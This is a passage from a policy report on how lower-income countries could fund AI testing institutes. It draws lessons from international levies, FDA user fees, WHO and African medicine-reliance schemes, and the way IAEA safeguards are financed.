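The draft's interim sharing formula is still useful to anyone planning an international AI levy because it shows that how the money is shared can matter as much to a country like Malawi as the levy's rate. Half of the money would go to countries, with only 20% of that half divided equally and most of the rest divided according to biodiversity. If the $50 million AI levy described above divided only 20% of its money equally, each lower-income country could count on about $77,000, less than a third of the cost of a small unit.

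### Why some of these charges raised money

| Charge | Money raised | Why companies or customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU supervisory fee | €54.8 million levied in 2025 | They owe it by law |
| Influenza contribution | $28 million a year | They use WHO's flu network |
| Airline ticket charge | About $130 million a year | It is part of the ticket price |
| Cali Fund | $7,085 in about 20 months | They choose to |

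Each of the three charges that raised money is a legal debt or a condition for getting something the payer needs. Anyone can download the genetic data behind the Cali Fund without contributing to it.

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the Cali Fund is much newer than the flu and airline charges. In the same AFP report, a researcher at the French think tank IDDRI said that the small total alone was not enough to judge the fund, because governments could still create the right conditions. But the fund would need those conditions to raise large sums, and governments had not created them by October 2026.

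It also helps when a levy applies to a small group of companies and it is clear who owes what. The EU and WHO collect a known total from companies they can identify. The Cali Fund asks a much larger group to work out for themselves whether they use genetic data and how much they owe, and governments meeting in Armenia were still asking for views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

The flu contribution is a useful precedent for countries that lack the power to tax a foreign company, because they could ask for contributions in return for something AI companies want from them. Public contracts would suit this better than test questions, which have to stay secret. A group of governments could agree to buy AI products only from companies that contribute to a shared testing budget. This would reach fewer companies than a tax, but it wouldn't require a tax treaty or a court that can enforce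 a bill in California.

### The UN proposal and other ideas for AI

The United Nations Secretary-General's July 2025 report suggests that a consortium of large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". The money would go to a proposed global fund for building AI capacity.

The report does not define which transactions would count or estimate their total value. Each $1 trillion of transactions would yield between $100 million and $500 million. To raise $1 billion in a year, the lower end of the proposed fund's initial size, the consortium would need $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one.

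The report says that such small percentages would be virtually imperceptible to customers and shareholders, but for shareholders that depends on how much of each transaction the platform keeps. On a $100 purchase, 0.05% is five cents. If the platform earns $2 from the purchase, that is 2.5% of its revenue, which shareholders would notice.

A more serious problem is that the contribution would be voluntary, although the report models its rates and ambition on compulsory charges. It cites two successful precedents, Unitaid's ticket charge and the universal service funds that pay for telephone networks in unprofitable areas. Passengers cannot decline the ticket charge, and telephone companies generally pay into the funds because a law or licence requires it. Given the Cali Fund's record, a lower-income country should not hire anyone on the basis of this proposal.

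In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a much higher rate. He told Axios that governments might take about 3% of the revenue from AI use and redistribute it, because he expected AI to destroy many jobs. At that rate, about $167 million of sales would fund an institute costing $5 million. But Amodei meant the money to compensate workers, so testing would have to compete with them for it.

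### What a national levy could look like

A middle-sized country could set the budget first, as the EU does, and then divide it among companies by their number of users. If the country wanted $3 million a year for a national institute, and four chatbots with a total of 40 million monthly users operated there, each company would owe 7.5 cents per user. A company with 20 million users would owe $1.5 million, and one with 4 million would owe $300,000.

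Capping each company's fee at a share of its local sales protects companies whose users mostly pay nothing. If the cap is 1% and the largest company has $100 million in local sales, it owes $1 million instead of $1.5 million. The government must then cover the missing $500,000 or divide it among the other three companies. The law should specify which in advance, because otherwise the institute won't know its budget until the companies resolve their dispute.

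A levy capped at 1% of AI companies' sales in a country would be fairly predictable, and the programme could continue if one company left. It would raise enough money only where sales are large. In Malawi, with sales of $1.2 million, it would raise at most $12,000, so the country would have to join its neighbours in a shared levy or rely on other funding.

The levy would also raise nothing from a bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, unless the law covers deployers too. Payment would not give the institute any right to inspect a model, so the law would have to require access separately, as the DSA does for data.

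### Objections

Passengers openly pay Unitaid's charge, and AI companies would probably pass at least part of a levy on to chatbot users. A 1% levy would add at most about 20 cents a month to a $20 subscription, a small cost for finding out whether the product gives dangerous medical advice in the customer's own language. Free users would pay nothing directly, though a company could give them a weaker model or more advertisements.

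A company might also leave a small market rather than pay. The EU's experience is of little help in judging this risk, because few companies can afford to give up a market of 450 million people. In Malawi, the $12,000 levy would matter less than the cost of registering, counting users and filing returns, which could easily exceed it. A government can reduce the risk by exempting companies below a certain size and by sharing one registration form and one collector with its neighbours. Exempting the smallest markets from the levy would also be sensible, because they would lose almost no income and their citizens would keep access to the product.

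The risk of American retaliation is harder to deal with. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax on digital services, and two days later Canada dropped the tax. India had abolished its 6% tax on online advertising that April, while negotiating with Washington. But retaliation is not automatic. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

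A testing levy is easier to defend than a digital tax because it recovers the cost of a particular service and applies to any company above a threshold. Peers notes that nearly half the companies under the EU's strictest DSA rules are not American, but the Trump administration has attacked the DSA anyway. Even a neutral levy would fall mainly on American companies, because they own the leading chatbots in most countries.

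A 10% tariff on $100 million of exports to the United States would cost $10 million, which is 40 times the $250,000 budget of a small testing unit. A minister in a small exporting country could reasonably decide not to risk such a tariff to fund the unit. A bloc of countries has more bargaining power, and a clause in a public contract attracts less attention than a tax, but neither removes the risk.

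The finance ministry may divert the levy income to other uses. To make this harder, a country can write the levy's purpose into law, put the income in a separate account and publish the accounts every year. The European Commission treats its fee as "external assigned revenue", which EU budget law reserves for a stated purpose. When the Commission spent €15.7 million less than expected in 2025, partly because it hired staff later than planned, it committed to counting the surplus in its estimate for 2027, which should lower later fees. Even with these rules, the ministry can leave the levy alone and cut the institute's ordinary grant by the same amount. A law can also set a minimum grant, although a parliament short of money can amend it.

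The last objection is that evaluators will go easy on the companies that fund them. A levy reduces this danger because a company cannot stop paying after a bad report. But if the institute's income is a percentage of sales, it still loses money when hospitals stop buying a popular product because of its tests. A fixed budget prevents this loss because the other companies make up the difference, at least until they reach their caps.

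A company that provides half the budget could still lobby the government to cut the levy, or delay the institute's work with lawsuits. The law should therefore keep companies that pay the levy off the board that chooses the tests and give them no say over publication. It could also limit any one company's share of the budget to, say, a quarter, with public money covering the rest. In a country where almost everyone uses ChatGPT, the government would then have to fund most of the institute, because OpenAI's share would be capped and other companies would owe little.

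## Drug regulation: user fees, shared reviews and reliance

Malawi cannot raise enough from chatbot subscriptions to pay for an AI testing unit. It also could not afford to review every imported medicine from scratch, yet it still decides which medicines its pharmacies may sell. Drug regulators in small countries manage this by charging companies fees and by reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment in reaching their own decision. Reliance reduces the work they have to fund.

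### How the American user fee works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. In the budget year that ended in September 2025, the agency spent $1.76 billion on reviewing drugs, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees covered $1.36 billion of that, or 77%, and taxes covered the rest.

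A company pays the FDA about $4.3 million to apply for approval of a new drug if the application needs clinical trial data, and half that if it doesn't. It then pays about $404,000 a year for each approved product. The FDA aims to get 80% of its fee income from the yearly charge, which makes the total steadier. In 2024, application fees were 25% below estimate and yearly fees were 6% above, so the total was almost exactly on target. The FDA also keeps a reserve. It raises the next year's fees if it expects the reserve to fall below ten weeks of spending, and lowers them if it expects more than fourteen.

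An AI testing unit could steady its income the same way, by charging a registration fee and then a smaller yearly fee for each product still in use.

The FDA pools the fees, so a company's payment does not buy the review of its own drug. The law also limits how far Congress can replace tax money with fees. The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug review, based on 1997 spending and adjusted for inflation. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million and actual tax spending was $399 million, so Congress could have cut $111 million without breaking the rule.

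Small companies can request a fee waiver for their first application, and drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt from the application fee. In 2025, applicants paid no fee for the equivalent of 51 full applications and paid the fee for 68.

The industry has the most influence when the law comes up for renewal every five years. BIO (2026), the American biotechnology industry's lobby group, points out that the FDA will lose its power to collect the fees on 30 September 2027 unless Congress acts. At each renewal, companies jointly negotiate the terms on which the FDA gets three-quarters of its drug review budget. A country that wants a fee for AI testing could avoid this by making the fee permanent and letting parliament amend it when necessary.

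### Whether deadlines made drugs less safe

FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* explains that the agency accepted targets for the speed of its reviews when it began to collect fees. BIO credits this arrangement with largely ending the "drug lag", when Americans waited longer than Europeans for new medicines. Quick approval benefits the companies BIO represents, but it also benefits patients. The worry is that a reviewer short of time will approve a drug that needed more review.

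Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that FDA approvals clustered in the weeks before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Such withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers defended their conclusion.

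Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, such as withdrawals and new serious warnings. However, products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, so speed alone does not explain the result. Some reviews may run until the deadline because the evidence for those drugs is more doubtful.

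Faster approval also saves lives. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. The law therefore probably did more good than harm, even if its deadlines led to some bad approvals.

A testing institute that depends on fees will face similar pressure, usually just before a product launch. It can reasonably promise a date for its report if it is free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient.

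### Fees in smaller markets

A regulator in a small country can't charge anything like $4.3 million, because many companies would stop applying. The fees it does collect are useful only if the treasury lets it keep them. South Africa's old medicines council passed its fees on to the treasury, but the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), which replaced it in 2018, keeps its fees and also receives a government grant.

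Fee income also affects whether regulators will cooperate. In ZaZiBoNa, a scheme in which southern African regulators review medicines together, companies still pay each country separately. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) attributes countries' quick decision to join partly to the fact that they would keep both this revenue and the power to decide. A plan for shared AI testing that took fees away from national units would probably meet more resistance.

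### How a country relies on WHO's review

An Indian manufacturer that wants to sell a generic HIV tablet in Zambia can first apply to WHO for prequalification, a voluntary review in which WHO assesses the company's data and checks that the factory meets WHO standards. Companies apply because United Nations agencies and other large buyers of medicines for poorer countries look for WHO's approval.

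Prequalification does not give the company the right to sell anything in Zambia. For that it can use WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The company sends Zambia's regulator the technical data that WHO approved, updated for any later changes, and pays Zambia's usual fee.
2. WHO puts its assessment, inspection and test results on a secure website. Only a named official at the regulator can open them, under a confidentiality agreement.
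3. The regulator checks that the tablet is the same one and that WHO's findings hold in Zambia. Climate matters, for example, because heat and humidity can spoil a tablet sooner.
4. The regulator makes its own decision and may refuse the product.

A regulator that agrees to use WHO's collaborative registration procedure commits to deciding within 90 days, according to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* gives the aim as 90 working days, or about four months. Either is much shorter than the two years that Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* conservatively estimates for ordinary registration. The same report puts the median time under the procedure at 90 days.

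Countries can move much faster in an emergency. In February 2021 WHO listed the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use. Within 15 days, 101 of 145 countries had approved it or issued import permits, according to figures Azatyan (2022) presented for WHO. This is a best case, because an import permit can require less checking than an approval and few governments wanted to be seen delaying a vaccine.

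The collaborative procedure works only if the regulator can read the full review. WHO once prequalified some medicines largely because a trusted regulator, such as the European one, had already approved them. This saved WHO work, but WHO then had no full assessment and inspection reports of its own to share, so countries could not use the procedure for those medicines. A ministry that reads a redacted AI evaluation has the same problem, because it can't check whether the conclusion applies to its own hospitals.

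WHO also monitors products after approval. If a company changes a tablet's ingredients or the factory that makes it, the company reports the change to WHO, which decides whether the product still meets its standards. Some smaller changes count as approved if WHO raises no objection within 30 days (WHO, 2018). When a product's status changes and national regulators may need to act, WHO tells them and encourages them to base their own decisions on its finding.

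Rethink Priorities estimates that manufacturers' fees supply about 30% of the money for prequalification, the Gates Foundation about 20%, and Unitaid about 50%. Unitaid receives the charge on airline tickets, so passengers flying from France help pay for reviews that regulators in Zambia can use.

Donors supply 70% of the budget, and they also affect which products WHO reviews. Unitaid's money goes mainly to medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. This is sensible given how many people those diseases kill, but a country with a different priority has to find another funder.

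### Joint reviews in southern Africa

Many medicines never go through prequalification. In 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to review some of these together under a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. By 2020, 13 of the 16 countries in the Southern African Development Community (SADC) were taking part. Nine of them, including Malawi, had the staff and legal powers to do reviews, and the others mostly observed.

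A company sends the same application to at least two active members and agrees to a joint review. One country writes the first assessment, another checks it, and WHO then checks the quality of both reports. Assessors from all the countries discuss the product at a quarterly meeting. The group recommends approval or rejection, and each country then makes its own decision.

The group had considered 289 products by October 2019, 95% of them generics. Of the 203 it had finished, it recommended 56% and rejected 20%, and companies withdrew the rest. By February 2024 it had considered more than 350 products in 44 sessions, according to SADC (2024).

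Joint reviews are not especially quick. The median time to a recommendation was 5 months in 2014, matched the 9-month target in most later years, and reached 18 months in 2018. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative Medicines Registration Initiative* reports a median of 12 months for the 333 products assessed by December 2021, by which time it counts all 16 SADC countries as participants. It also reports that some members take much longer when they review products on their own. The figures from Sithole and colleagues exclude the time countries spend before the joint review starts and after it ends.

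The scheme is cheap. Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* that each joint recommendation cost $2,768 and that countries went on to register 152 of the 235 jointly assessed products (65%). They take the other 83 as a sign that countries don't fully use the joint assessments, but some of those products may have failed the assessment.

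East Africa's joint review scheme shows more clearly how national delays can offset the time saved. The median time for a joint review fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, but countries then took a median of seven months to register a product after the recommendation, against a target of three.

ZaZiBoNa also handles only a small part of each country's work. According to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*, it accounted for 11% of Zimbabwe's registrations in 2017 and 2019 and 4% in 2018, so Zimbabwe still needs its own regulator for the rest.

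The country that hosts a meeting pays for it, and companies pay for factory inspections. WHO, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and a British aid programme have also supported the scheme. Sithole and colleagues expect it to survive without these partners because it costs so little and members have invested in it from the start. Two of them worked for Zimbabwe's regulator, which coordinates the scheme, so they had a reason to be optimistic about it. A version for animal medicines, which opened a pilot in 2022, stalled. *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa* attributes this to a shortage of assessors and of money for meetings, though the work has since resumed.

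Richer members can use the joint work too. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, is one of the strongest on the continent, yet in February 2026 it published a process for relying on ZaZiBoNa's assessments (SAHPRA, 2026).

### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union is trying to do something similar for the whole continent. Its members adopted a treaty to create an African Medicines Agency (AMA) in 2019, which took effect in 2021. The agency began work in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025. In October 2026, Nigeria became the 34th of the African Union's 55 members to ratify the treaty (Obinna, 2026, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*). South Africa had not ratified it by July 2026 (Adepoju, 2026, *Africa’s New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*).

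AMA gives scientific opinions on medicines but cannot license them. Each country decides what to do with an opinion. The director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, told Adepoju that AMA would concentrate on vaccines, complex products and medicines of public health importance, because it would add little to a review of paracetamol. An AI network could likewise leave simple products to national units.

*The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that began in 2023, in which 78 assessors and 72 inspectors from across the continent reviewed 21 medicines. By October 2025 they had approved 12, rejected 2 and put off 7. Approvals took 194 to 208 days, just inside the 210-day target. Côte d'Ivoire then approved a product in 2 working days, Tanzania in 10, Ghana in 21 and Zambia in 28. These four are selected examples, and the agency's own director-general co-wrote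 the article. It also reports that many other regulators went back to full national reviews, often because their laws didn't let them rely on the agency's opinion or because nobody had settled what should happen after it.

AMA's finances are less certain than its methods. Each member owes $100,000 in starting money, according to TND News Uganda (2026), and Seychelles promised $200,000. If all 34 members paid the basic amount, AMA would raise $3.4 million, less than half of its planned staff costs of $7.57 million for eight months of 2025. The European Union has granted €10 million for setting AMA up, but the money went to the EU's own regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), to pay for the support it gives AMA, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. AMA's members can set yearly contributions, and the agency plans to charge companies for reviews and inspections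 later. As of July 2026, it had not published a detailed budget.

AMA planned a core team of 43. If the $7.57 million for staff was for all of them, each post would cost about $264,000 over a full year, including allowances, recruitment and training. At that rate, the 60 people in the regional AI institute budgeted earlier would cost about $16 million a year instead of $4.5 million. Some of AMA's costs were one-off setup costs, but a government should find out whose pay scale a shared institute will use before agreeing to fund it.

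### How regulators decide whom to trust

A regulator that relies on a neighbour's review needs evidence that the neighbour is competent. WHO provides this by rating medicines regulators from level 1 to level 4 after examining their laws, staff, inspections and laboratories. Level 3 means a stable regulator that works well. In WHO's African Region, which excludes Egypt and some other North African countries, the number at level 3 rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025). By October 2026 the whole continent had ten, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

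AMA will begin by drawing on these agencies. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge the danger that strong regulators will lead the reviews while weak ones only accept the results, so the gap between them never closes. Kenya had a similarly limited role in the joint AI tests. ZaZiBoNa reduces the problem by using its meetings for training and by having countries take turns writing the first assessment, though only countries that can already do a review get a turn.

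### Where the comparison with AI fails

A company needs a licence before it can sell a medicine, and it has to supply the evidence to get one. The regulator can assume that next year's tablets will be the same as the ones it approved. Imported AI models usually meet none of these conditions. OpenAI does not need Malawi's permission to offer ChatGPT there, does not have to give Malawi any test results, and can change the model at any time.

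The missing evidence has the largest effect on cost. ZaZiBoNa can produce a recommendation for $2,768 because its assessors read studies that the drug company has already paid for. An AI evaluator usually has to produce the evidence itself, which is why the pre-launch audit in the earlier loan example cost $90,000. Sharing evaluations could therefore save more money in AI than in medicine, but somebody has to pay for the first test.

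Software that diagnoses disease is an exception in many countries, which regulate it as a medical device, so its maker may need approval. One of the seven expert committees that AMA set up in October 2026 covers medical devices, diagnostics and "emerging technologies". A health ministry should ask its medicines regulator what powers it has before drafting an AI law. Medical device rules usually won't cover a general chatbot, because the company doesn't sell it as a medical product, even if people use it as one.

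WHO (2017) lists what a regulator needs before it can rely on somebody else's review. Most of the list applies to AI as well, although the conditions are harder to meet:

| What reliance requires | For a medicine | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The same product | The company shows that the tablet is identical | The buyer needs the same model version, instructions, documents and filters |
| The same essential data | The company files the same studies everywhere | The evaluator shares its questions, answers and scores |
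| Full reports from a trusted reviewer | WHO shares its assessments and inspections | Companies may have required redactions |
| Findings that hold locally | The regulator considers climate and local rules | Local testers check language, customs and services |
| Protection of secrets | A named official reads the files on a secure website | The same method can protect test questions and company data |
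| Follow-up after approval | The company reports changes | The contract has to require it |

Anyone can easily check that an unmodified open-weight model is the same product by comparing the digital fingerprints of two files. With a closed model, the buyer depends on the company to say which version is running.

### What can still carry over

Buyers can partly make up for missing legal requirements. WHO prequalification is voluntary, but companies apply because it helps them sell. If several health ministries agreed to buy only chatbots that came with a standard file of test results, companies would have a reason to produce one. The file would need to identify the exact version, list the languages tested, include the failures as well as the scores, and name whoever paid for the tests. A company would prepare it once and send it to every ministry, as drug makers do with their applications.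 The ministries should still check any results that come from the company's own tests.

Suppose Zambia has tested a health chatbot in Nyanja and Malawi wants to buy the same product. Nyanja is the same language as Malawi's Chichewa, so much of the Zambian work should be useful. Malawi's testers would read the full report, confirm that the supplier is offering the same version with the same instructions, and then test what differs in Malawi, such as local words for symptoms, emergency numbers and the medicines that clinics stock. If they wrote 200 prompts and sent each one five times, two people spending three minutes each on every one of the 1,000 answers would need 100 hours between them. At the $8 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost $800, plus the cost of writing the prompts.

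Relying on Zambia's test saves money only if Malawi accepts the parts that Zambia did well. East Africa's seven-month delays show how easily a second check can turn into a second full review. Malawi could set a deadline for its check, as regulators do in WHO's procedure, and decide in advance which results would justify repeating the whole test.

A maturity rating would help Malawi judge whether Zambia's unit deserved this trust. AEF-1, the standard that outside evaluators drew up, covers the conditions of a single evaluation, while a rating would assess whether the institution can keep its staff, repeat old tests, protect secret questions and publish findings that embarrass its own government. It would also show funders where money was most needed. The raters should include people from lower-income countries, since a scale written only for institutes like Britain's would probably give too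 much credit for expensive computers.

Reliance can also spread a mistake. If the Zambian testers missed a dangerous answer and every neighbour accepted their report, the error would reach more patients than if each country had tested separately. Reviewing the report might not reveal the error, just as rereading the pulse oximeters' calibration data would not have revealed their fault if the sample included few Black people. The local check should include some new questions written by people who have not seen the first test. Countries should also tell one another when a product fails after approval, as drug regulators share reports of side effects.

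Approval should also expire for products that change often. WHO's rules for medicines separate small changes from those that need a new review, and a contract for an AI system could do the same. The supplier would only need to give notice of a corrected phone number, but would have to have the product retested before nurses could use it with a new underlying model. The supplier should pay for the retest through a fee fixed in the contract. Otherwise, the testing unit would have to spend money set aside for other products on each upgrade.

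## Nuclear safeguards: inspection paid for by assessed shares

Drug companies pay regulators because they want permission to sell, but nuclear inspectors get most of their money from governments, including the ones they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bills each of its 180 member states every year for an assessed contribution, a payment owed under an agreed scale. The amount doesn't depend on what the inspectors find. For 2026, Uganda owes about €42,000 and Germany owes about €24 million.

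### What the inspectors do

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Most countries promised never to build nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also obliges them to accept inspection. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find, measure the material, and install seals and cameras.

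For loose material such as uranium powder, the check works like a warehouse account:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 519 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing kilogram.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It spent €164.4 million of its regular budget on verification that year (IAEA, *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024*, 2025). That is about €55,000 per field activity, including the cost of supporting laboratories and office staff.

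*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The verification money is enough to run 17 of the regional AI institutes budgeted earlier. The IAEA also receives voluntary contributions, which made up about €246 million (34.7%) of its €708.2 million revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries.

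### How the IAEA works out each bill

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets out the method for 2026:

1. **Start with the United Nations scale.** This mostly follows each country's share of world income, with reductions for poverty and debt. The least developed countries pay at most 0.01% each.
2. **Adjust it to the IAEA's membership.** The United States pays 25%, and the 21 members with the smallest shares pay 0.001% each. The IAEA multiplies every other country's UN share by 0.962 so that the total comes to 100%. The result is the country's base rate.
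3. **Split the budget in two.** Every member pays its base rate on the part that does not fund safeguards.
4. **Share out the safeguards cost.** Most members pay their base rate here too, but 41 poorer ones pay only 88% of it. A group of 32 mostly rich members covers the difference.

The multiplier in the second step is the share left for the other countries on the IAEA's scale divided by their share on the UN's scale: (100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 0.962.

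The French edition, the IAEA's *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), gives each country's figures. The IAEA bills partly in euros and partly in dollars, and the table's totals count one euro as one dollar, as the IAEA's budget does.

| | Germany | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| UN share | 5.692% | 0.010% |
| IAEA base rate | 5.475% | 0.010% |
| Bill for safeguards | €9,446,000 | €15,200 |
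| Bill for everything else | €14,594,000 | €26,700 |
| **Total** | **€24,040,000** | **€41,800** |

Germany pays 575 times as much as Uganda. Malawi, with a base rate of 0.003%, pays about €12,500, so a very poor country can be a full member for less than the cost of one junior engineer.

The scale bases each country's share on income, regardless of how much inspection it needs. An IAEA paper from 1990 lists alternatives, including charges based on the number of nuclear plants or the days inspectors spend in a country. Such a charge would have made the countries inspected most pay more, but also given them a reason to object to each extra inspection.

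### A discount that has almost disappeared

The IAEA calls the reduction for poorer members "shielding". It dates from the early 1970s, when the new treaty was about to make safeguards much more expensive. Members agreed on terms that would in practice hold developing countries' safeguards payments at their 1971 level, according to an IAEA account of the negotiations. By 2000 the reduction covered 97 members, and the other 32 paid the difference.

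That year the members decided to phase it out. They sorted the shielded countries into four groups, three by income per head and one for the least developed countries. Under IAEA rules, the groups stayed fixed for the whole period, with some exceptions. The richest group reached the full rate in 2012, the second in 2019 and the third, which includes China and India, in 2024. The last group's rate rises by two percentage points a year and should reach the full rate in 2032.

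The remaining discount saves Uganda about €2,100 in 2026 and costs Germany about €6,000. It totals roughly €71,000 for all 41 countries, or 0.04% of the safeguards bill. Viet Nam receives 44% of that, because its base rate is 0.153% and no other country in the group has a rate above 0.010%. Poor members' protection now comes almost entirely from the UN scale. A new organisation could use that scale without the special discount, or at least review every few years which countries qualify.

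### The part poorer members want most is voluntary

The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology, for example to treat cancer or breed hardier crops. Most of the money for these projects comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. Members agree on a yearly target for the fund, €98 million for 2027, but paying their shares is voluntary. The regular budget pays only for managing the programme, at €31.1 million a year.

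A government that doesn't pay its assessed share of the safeguards budget falls into debt, but it can decline to fund technical cooperation, such as a radiotherapy project in Kampala, without breaking any rule. The Group of 77 complained in May 2026 that the money for technical cooperation was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". It wants the technical cooperation fund's target to rise with the regular budget and the number of countries drawing on the fund.

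An international AI testing body could easily reproduce this split. Rich members would use the assessed budget to pay for work on their own concerns, such as dangerous frontier models, and leave the training of testers in Lilongwe to donors. Poorer countries would do better to insist, before joining, that the same budget pay for both.

Earmarked money, which the giver restricts to a named purpose, is even less steady. In 2024 contributions for the IAEA's assistance to Ukraine fell by €23.2 million and contributions for its cancer programme fell by €10.6 million, while contributions for a new food programme rose by €6.9 million. Managers cannot easily move cancer specialists to work on food. Donors also pay for much of the IAEA's work on protecting nuclear material from theft, and the EU (2026) considers that work too dependent on them. For 2026 the IAEA listed a further €187.6 million of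 work that it could do only if someone volunteered to pay for it.

### Members that pay late, and budgets that stand still

IAEA members do not always pay their assessed shares on time. In 2023 the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that members owed more than €200 million and that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Members then paid, and by the end of 2024 the IAEA had collected 97% of that year's bills. Members owed €48.8 million in regular contributions at that point. A year later they owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the year's assessment. The EU (2026) called the increase unprecedented.

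The main penalty for not paying is weak. A country loses its vote when its debt reaches two years' contributions, and even then the other members may let it vote if the cause was beyond its control (quoted in IAEA, 2024). On the 2026 scale, the United States could owe almost €220 million before it lost its vote. The IAEA has proposed raising its cash reserve to one month of the regular budget, or about €37 million. Members' debts at the end of 2025 were more than three times that amount.

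Inflation reduces what the budget can buy, though more slowly. The IAEA asked for a 3.8% increase in each of 2026 and 2027 to keep up with prices, and members approved none. This leaves the budget about €17 million below the request in the first year and €34 million below it in the second, because the second increase would have come on top of the first. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing. Staff account for 74% of the operating budget, so the IAEA can save only so much on travel and equipment before it has to leave posts empty.

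Even so, the IAEA is in a much better position than the African evaluators who depend on credits and short grants. It knows roughly how much money it will have next year, and no member can cancel its contribution because of an inspector's report. An AI institute with the same kind of income should hold at least three months of spending in reserve, because one late contribution could cause a small institute to miss payroll.

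### Borrowed laboratories and borrowed experts

Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up particles too small to see, which can reveal material that a country never declared. The IAEA analyses these samples at its own laboratories near Vienna and at more than twenty approved laboratories in member states. It codes the samples so that a laboratory does not know which country they came from, and it can send parts of the same sample to several laboratories and compare the results.

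AI evaluators could copy this cheaply. An institute in Nairobi could send the same Kiswahili answers to graders in Kenya and Tanzania without saying which company's model wrote them. If the two groups disagreed about what was harmful, the institute would know to check its scoring guide before publishing a ranking.

Governments also run national support programmes, which develop equipment for the inspectors, train them and lend the IAEA experts at no charge. In 2004 there were 17 national programmes and one run by the European Union, according to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2004*. Safeguards spending that year was $103.7 million from the regular budget and $16.3 million from voluntary contributions, so the outside help supplemented core funding that members already provided. A testing unit that borrowed an engineer from the British institute would benefit greatly, provided it chose the engineer's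 work and could carry on after the loan ended.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Under military rule, Argentina and Brazil each developed ways to enrich uranium, and each worried about what the other meant to do with it. In 1991 their civilian governments set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. The IAEA inspects the same plants and coordinates its visits with ABACC but reaches its own conclusions, which guards against the two neighbours agreeing to overlook something.

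ABACC costs only a few million dollars a year because it has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows roughly a hundred inspectors from the nuclear bodies of Brazil and Argentina. The two governments each pay half. If they split the bill in proportion to their IAEA assessments, Brazil would pay 74%. The equal split costs Argentina more, but it means neither country can claim to own the agency.

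Malawi would struggle to pay an equal share in a partnership with Nigeria. The exchange of inspectors is easier to adopt. Malawi's testing unit could examine a chatbot that Zambia's health ministry has bought, and Zambia's unit could do the same for Malawi, so neither would have to criticise its own government's purchase.

### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict what companies could deploy. A month later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. His advisory body on AI considered the idea in 2024 and did not recommend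 an agency at that stage, but thought states might need one with verification and enforcement powers if the risks grew.

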